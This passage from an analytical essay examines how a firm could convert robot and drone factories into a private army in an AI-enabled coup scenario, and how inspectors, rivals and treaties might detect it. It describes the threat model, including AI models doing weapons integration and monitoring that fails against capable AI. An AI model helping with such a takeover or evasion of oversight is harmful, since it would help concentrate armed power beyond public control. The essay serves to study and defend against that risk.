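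The supply chain for motors was still unfinished a week before the September deadline. Demarest (2026), in *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*, reported that the American start-up Vulcan Elements would make the magnets. It is building a plant of 1.1 million square feet (about 102,000 square metres) in North Carolina. At Wing's density, assembling 120,000 small drones a year would take less than a tenth of that floor. The magnet plant will presumably serve many other customers, but the comparison shows how much of a drone's footprint can lie outside the building that assembles it. A company that already makes its own motors could convert much faster than the Army has.

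### What gives an open factory away

If a factory is already public knowledge, investigators can learn very little from its size or its purchases of ordinary parts. They have to look for what turns a robot or delivery drone into a weapon.

Explosives are still the clearest sign at a civilian company, but they are a much weaker one at a defence contractor or on a military site. *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production* (Grant, 2026) reports that the depot agreed in August 2026 to let Darkhive, a private drone company, lease space and work on site. The arrangement is innocent, but where soldiers, contractors and weapons production routinely mix, an inspector could not treat military goods as suspicious.

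Weapons integration, which means fitting guns or warheads and making them work with the machine's software, is harder to explain away. It needs engineers with unusual skills, or an AI model that will do their job, and it changes the product's design. Testing comes next and may be the most visible step, because the company has to fire the weapons unless it relies on simulation alone.

Inspectors could not determine from these signs alone what the weapons are for. A firm with a lawful contract could integrate and test them in full view of the government, then give them different orders. Forethought also warns that a head of state could abuse procurement to build a personal guard. The factory would then have licences and official customers, and the only hostile part might be a line in the command software. Inspectors would need to find out who can give the machines orders, which they could not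 learn from a factory visit alone.

### The sceptic's reply

Outsiders have reasons to watch an open factory. Safety inspectors and insurers visit, and tax officials can compare purchases with sales. A company that made 20,000 robots a week would have to keep ten weeks of its entire output to assemble the garrison force, and customers would ask about their missing deliveries.

Rivals may be the best safeguard. They track one another's products, hire one another's staff and would gladly report a competitor that was arming itself. If several companies and the government all have robots, one company's army may also face others of similar size. Rules can help too. Colonel Eloy Martinez, who commands Rock Island, complained to Judson that laws and bureaucracy slow drone production there, but they probably also make it harder for one person to redirect an arsenal without anyone else finding out.

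This reply works well for today's robot industry, where no company dominates and even the largest sells thousands of machines rather than millions. It is weaker against Forethought's scenario, in which most of these safeguards are already gone. The company has replaced its employees, so no factory workers are left to report what it is building. Its lead in AI has left it with few serious rivals, and customers may depend on it too much to complain. A government could still order an inspection, but it might need the company's own AI to understand what it found.

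The scenario assumes an extraordinary concentration of power before the coup begins. This makes the scenario less likely, but it also means a government that waits for evidence of weapons might wait too long. One company's ability to convert its factories faster than the state could respond may be a more useful warning sign.

### Monitoring robot production

In a short appendix entry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose something close to this kind of monitoring. Countries would agree to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components as an early warning of automation. Monitors would see high-level financial data that companies normally keep private and would occasionally inspect sites. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea highly feasible and think it could be ready in one to two years.

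They are mainly interested in economic change, which they say makes the task easier because robots that transform an economy will be in widespread use. A secret robotics programme would be harder to monitor. In a separate entry, they propose inspecting military production for especially powerful new weapons. They think these inspections would take two to four years to prepare, and they expect political resistance and a loss of privacy. They also note that inspectors may not know what a novel weapon looks like.

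Scher and Thiergart also think many of the mechanisms would probably fail once AI matches human experts across many tasks, although AI could strengthen some of them. They think it is probably futile to try to design a system now that would be robust against superintelligent AI. This is a serious limit here, because the secret build-out claim and the open-industry scenario both assume AI of roughly this kind.

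Such an agreement has little precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. The other, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and its members have since abandoned it. The chemical treaty is the closer model for robots because it covers an industry that has to keep operating. But its inspectors can test for banned substances, while an armed robot and a warehouse robot may differ mainly in their software.

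A domestic version would be easier to start, since a government can require its own companies to report what they make. Forethought recommends substantial government oversight of weapons development that uses powerful AI, and argues that neither private companies nor small groups of officials should pursue it alone. Production reports could show how much a company could convert, and oversight of weapons work could reveal that the conversion had begun.

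Robot counts would be most useful while robots are scarce. In 2026 the garrison force would stand out in almost any register, because it equals several years of world humanoid production. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Astral Codex Ten gave 98.5 per cent as the proportion of advanced AI chips traced under a hypothetical treaty. If a register traced the same proportion of 20 million robots, 300,000 would remain untraced, more than the garrison force.
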